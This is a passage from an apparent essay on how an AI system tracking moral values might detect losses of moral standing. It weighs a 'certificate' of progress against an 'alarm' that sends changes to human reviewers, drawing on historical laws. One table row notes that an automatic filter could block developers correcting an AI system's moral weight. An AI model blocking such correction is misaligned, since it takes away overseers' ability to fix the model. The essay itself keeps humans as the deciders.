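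Germany in the 1930s suggests that Evans is too confident. Jews made up less than 1 per cent of the population. If each of them had fallen five points on a ten-point scale of life satisfaction, a rise of about 0.04 points for everyone else would have kept the average unchanged. Unemployment fell from about six million in early 1933 to under one million in 1937, which could easily have raised satisfaction by more than that. Evans warns that the proxy is better at comparing many populations than at judging one country over a short period, but a value-tracking system needs to judge short-term changes like this one. His measure also covers only human beings, so it would miss whatever the animals gained.

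Sauer's *Moral Teleology* counts welfare as one of several kinds of progress, along with greater equality, more liberty, proper expansions and contractions of the moral circle, fewer bad norms, more good ones, better compliance with norms and better moral knowledge. Ruiz adds institutions that make decent behaviour routine, such as protection for whistleblowers, and provisional safeguards for beings whose standing is uncertain. A list like this would let a machine count the end of duelling or of the taboo on lending at interest as progress, but someone would have to tell it which norms were bad.

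The measures will often conflict. The Belgian bans restricted religious liberty to reduce animal suffering. The Irish repeal increased women's liberty and reduced the protection of fetuses. If the machine accepts only changes that leave every measure the same or better, it will reject most good changes. If a good change has an independent 80 per cent chance of leaving each of nine measures no worse, the chance that none of them gets worse is 0.8⁹, or about 13 per cent.

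A majority vote among the measures would pass more changes, but the measures overlap. Sauer notes that the campaign for women's votes was about welfare, equality, liberty and moral status, so a vote would count one gain four times. Adding up weighted scores would avoid this only if the designer knew how to weigh liberty against animal suffering. Buchanan and Powell doubt that such comparisons are always possible. They accept that a society may improve in one respect and get worse in another, with no way to determine whether it has progressed overall.

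### A certificate or an alarm

All these repairs are meant to make the test good enough to certify that a change is progress and that the system may adopt it. The test could be used more modestly, as an alarm. Whenever a group would lose standing under a proposed change, the system would leave its values as they are and send the change to human reviewers.

The alarm has to respond to large losses of moral weight as well as to complete losses of moral standing. Otherwise it would have missed the Jewish Germans in the invented figures, whose weight stayed just above the threshold. It doesn't need to add up gains and losses, so the number of cattle in Germany doesn't affect the result. It also doesn't need to detect progress, because the system can consider changes such as the end of a harmless taboo in some other way.

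The list of beings also matters less when the test is an alarm that prompts a review than when it is a certificate of progress. Adding fetuses to the list can reverse a certificate's verdict on an abortion law, but with an alarm it only means that somebody reviews the law. A designer can therefore list every being that anyone has seriously thought to matter, without deciding which of them do.

| Change | Who loses | What the reviewers must decide |
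|---|---|---|
| German civil service law, 1933 | Jewish Germans | Whether ancestry bears on fitness for office |
| Australian Franchise Act, 1902 | Aboriginal people in four states | Whether race bears on voting |
| End of noble privileges in Germany, 1919 | Nobles | Whether they keep what every citizen has |
| Belgian slaughter bans, 2019 | Observant Jews and Muslims | Whether sparing animals pain justifies the burden |
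| Irish repeal, 2018 | Fetuses | Whether a fetus has standing, and what a woman owes it |
| Developer returns AI systems to a weight of 0 | AI systems | Whether AI systems have interests |

In the last row, reviewers can approve a correction that a filter would have blocked.

An alarm can be allowed more mistakes than a certificate because most of its mistakes do less harm. Suppose that one change in a hundred is a serious wrongful exclusion, and that the alarm catches 90 per cent of those but also goes off for 5 per cent of the other changes. Out of 10,000 changes, it catches 90 of the 100 bad ones and raises 495 false alarms, so only about 15 per cent of alarms are real. That record would be unacceptable for a certificate but might be tolerable for an alarm, since wrongful exclusion can do so much harm. However, reviewers who dismiss 85 alarms out of 100 may start dismissing them out of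 habit.

Many of the false alarms that are easy to dismiss would involve nobles. In 1999 Britain removed more than 600 hereditary peers from the House of Lords, the upper chamber of its parliament. The same Act let them vote in elections to the lower chamber, as other citizens already could. A reviewer could see in a minute that the peers had lost a privilege. If the designer avoided such reviews by turning off the alarm whenever the losers ended up on equal terms with everyone else, the test would also have missed the German slaughter law of 1933.

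Fetal status is a much harder case because people disagree about which alarms are false. Irish women lost protection in 1983 and fetuses lost it in 2018, so the alarm should go off both times. A supporter of abortion rights would call the second alarm false, and an opponent of abortion would call the first one false. Reviewing the alarms doesn't make the question easier than it was for Marquis and Thomson, and the answer may depend on who sits on the panel.

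The choice of reviewers also matters in the other cases. Officials in Berlin would probably have approved the civil service law, and the majority that excluded Aboriginal voters in 1902 would have approved that exclusion. Anderson's account of abolition suggests that a panel should include members of the group that is losing something. People from outside the society would help too, but neither remedy would let fetuses take part in the review.

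The system also needs values to act on while it waits for a review. If it keeps the old ones, a slow review favours whichever side won first, which in Ireland would have meant protecting fetuses after voters had decided otherwise. Where reviewers can't agree, the system could follow the law of the country where it operates and tell users that the moral question is disputed. That would work tolerably for abortion in a democracy, but in Germany in 1933 it would have meant obeying the law that dismissed Jewish civil servants.
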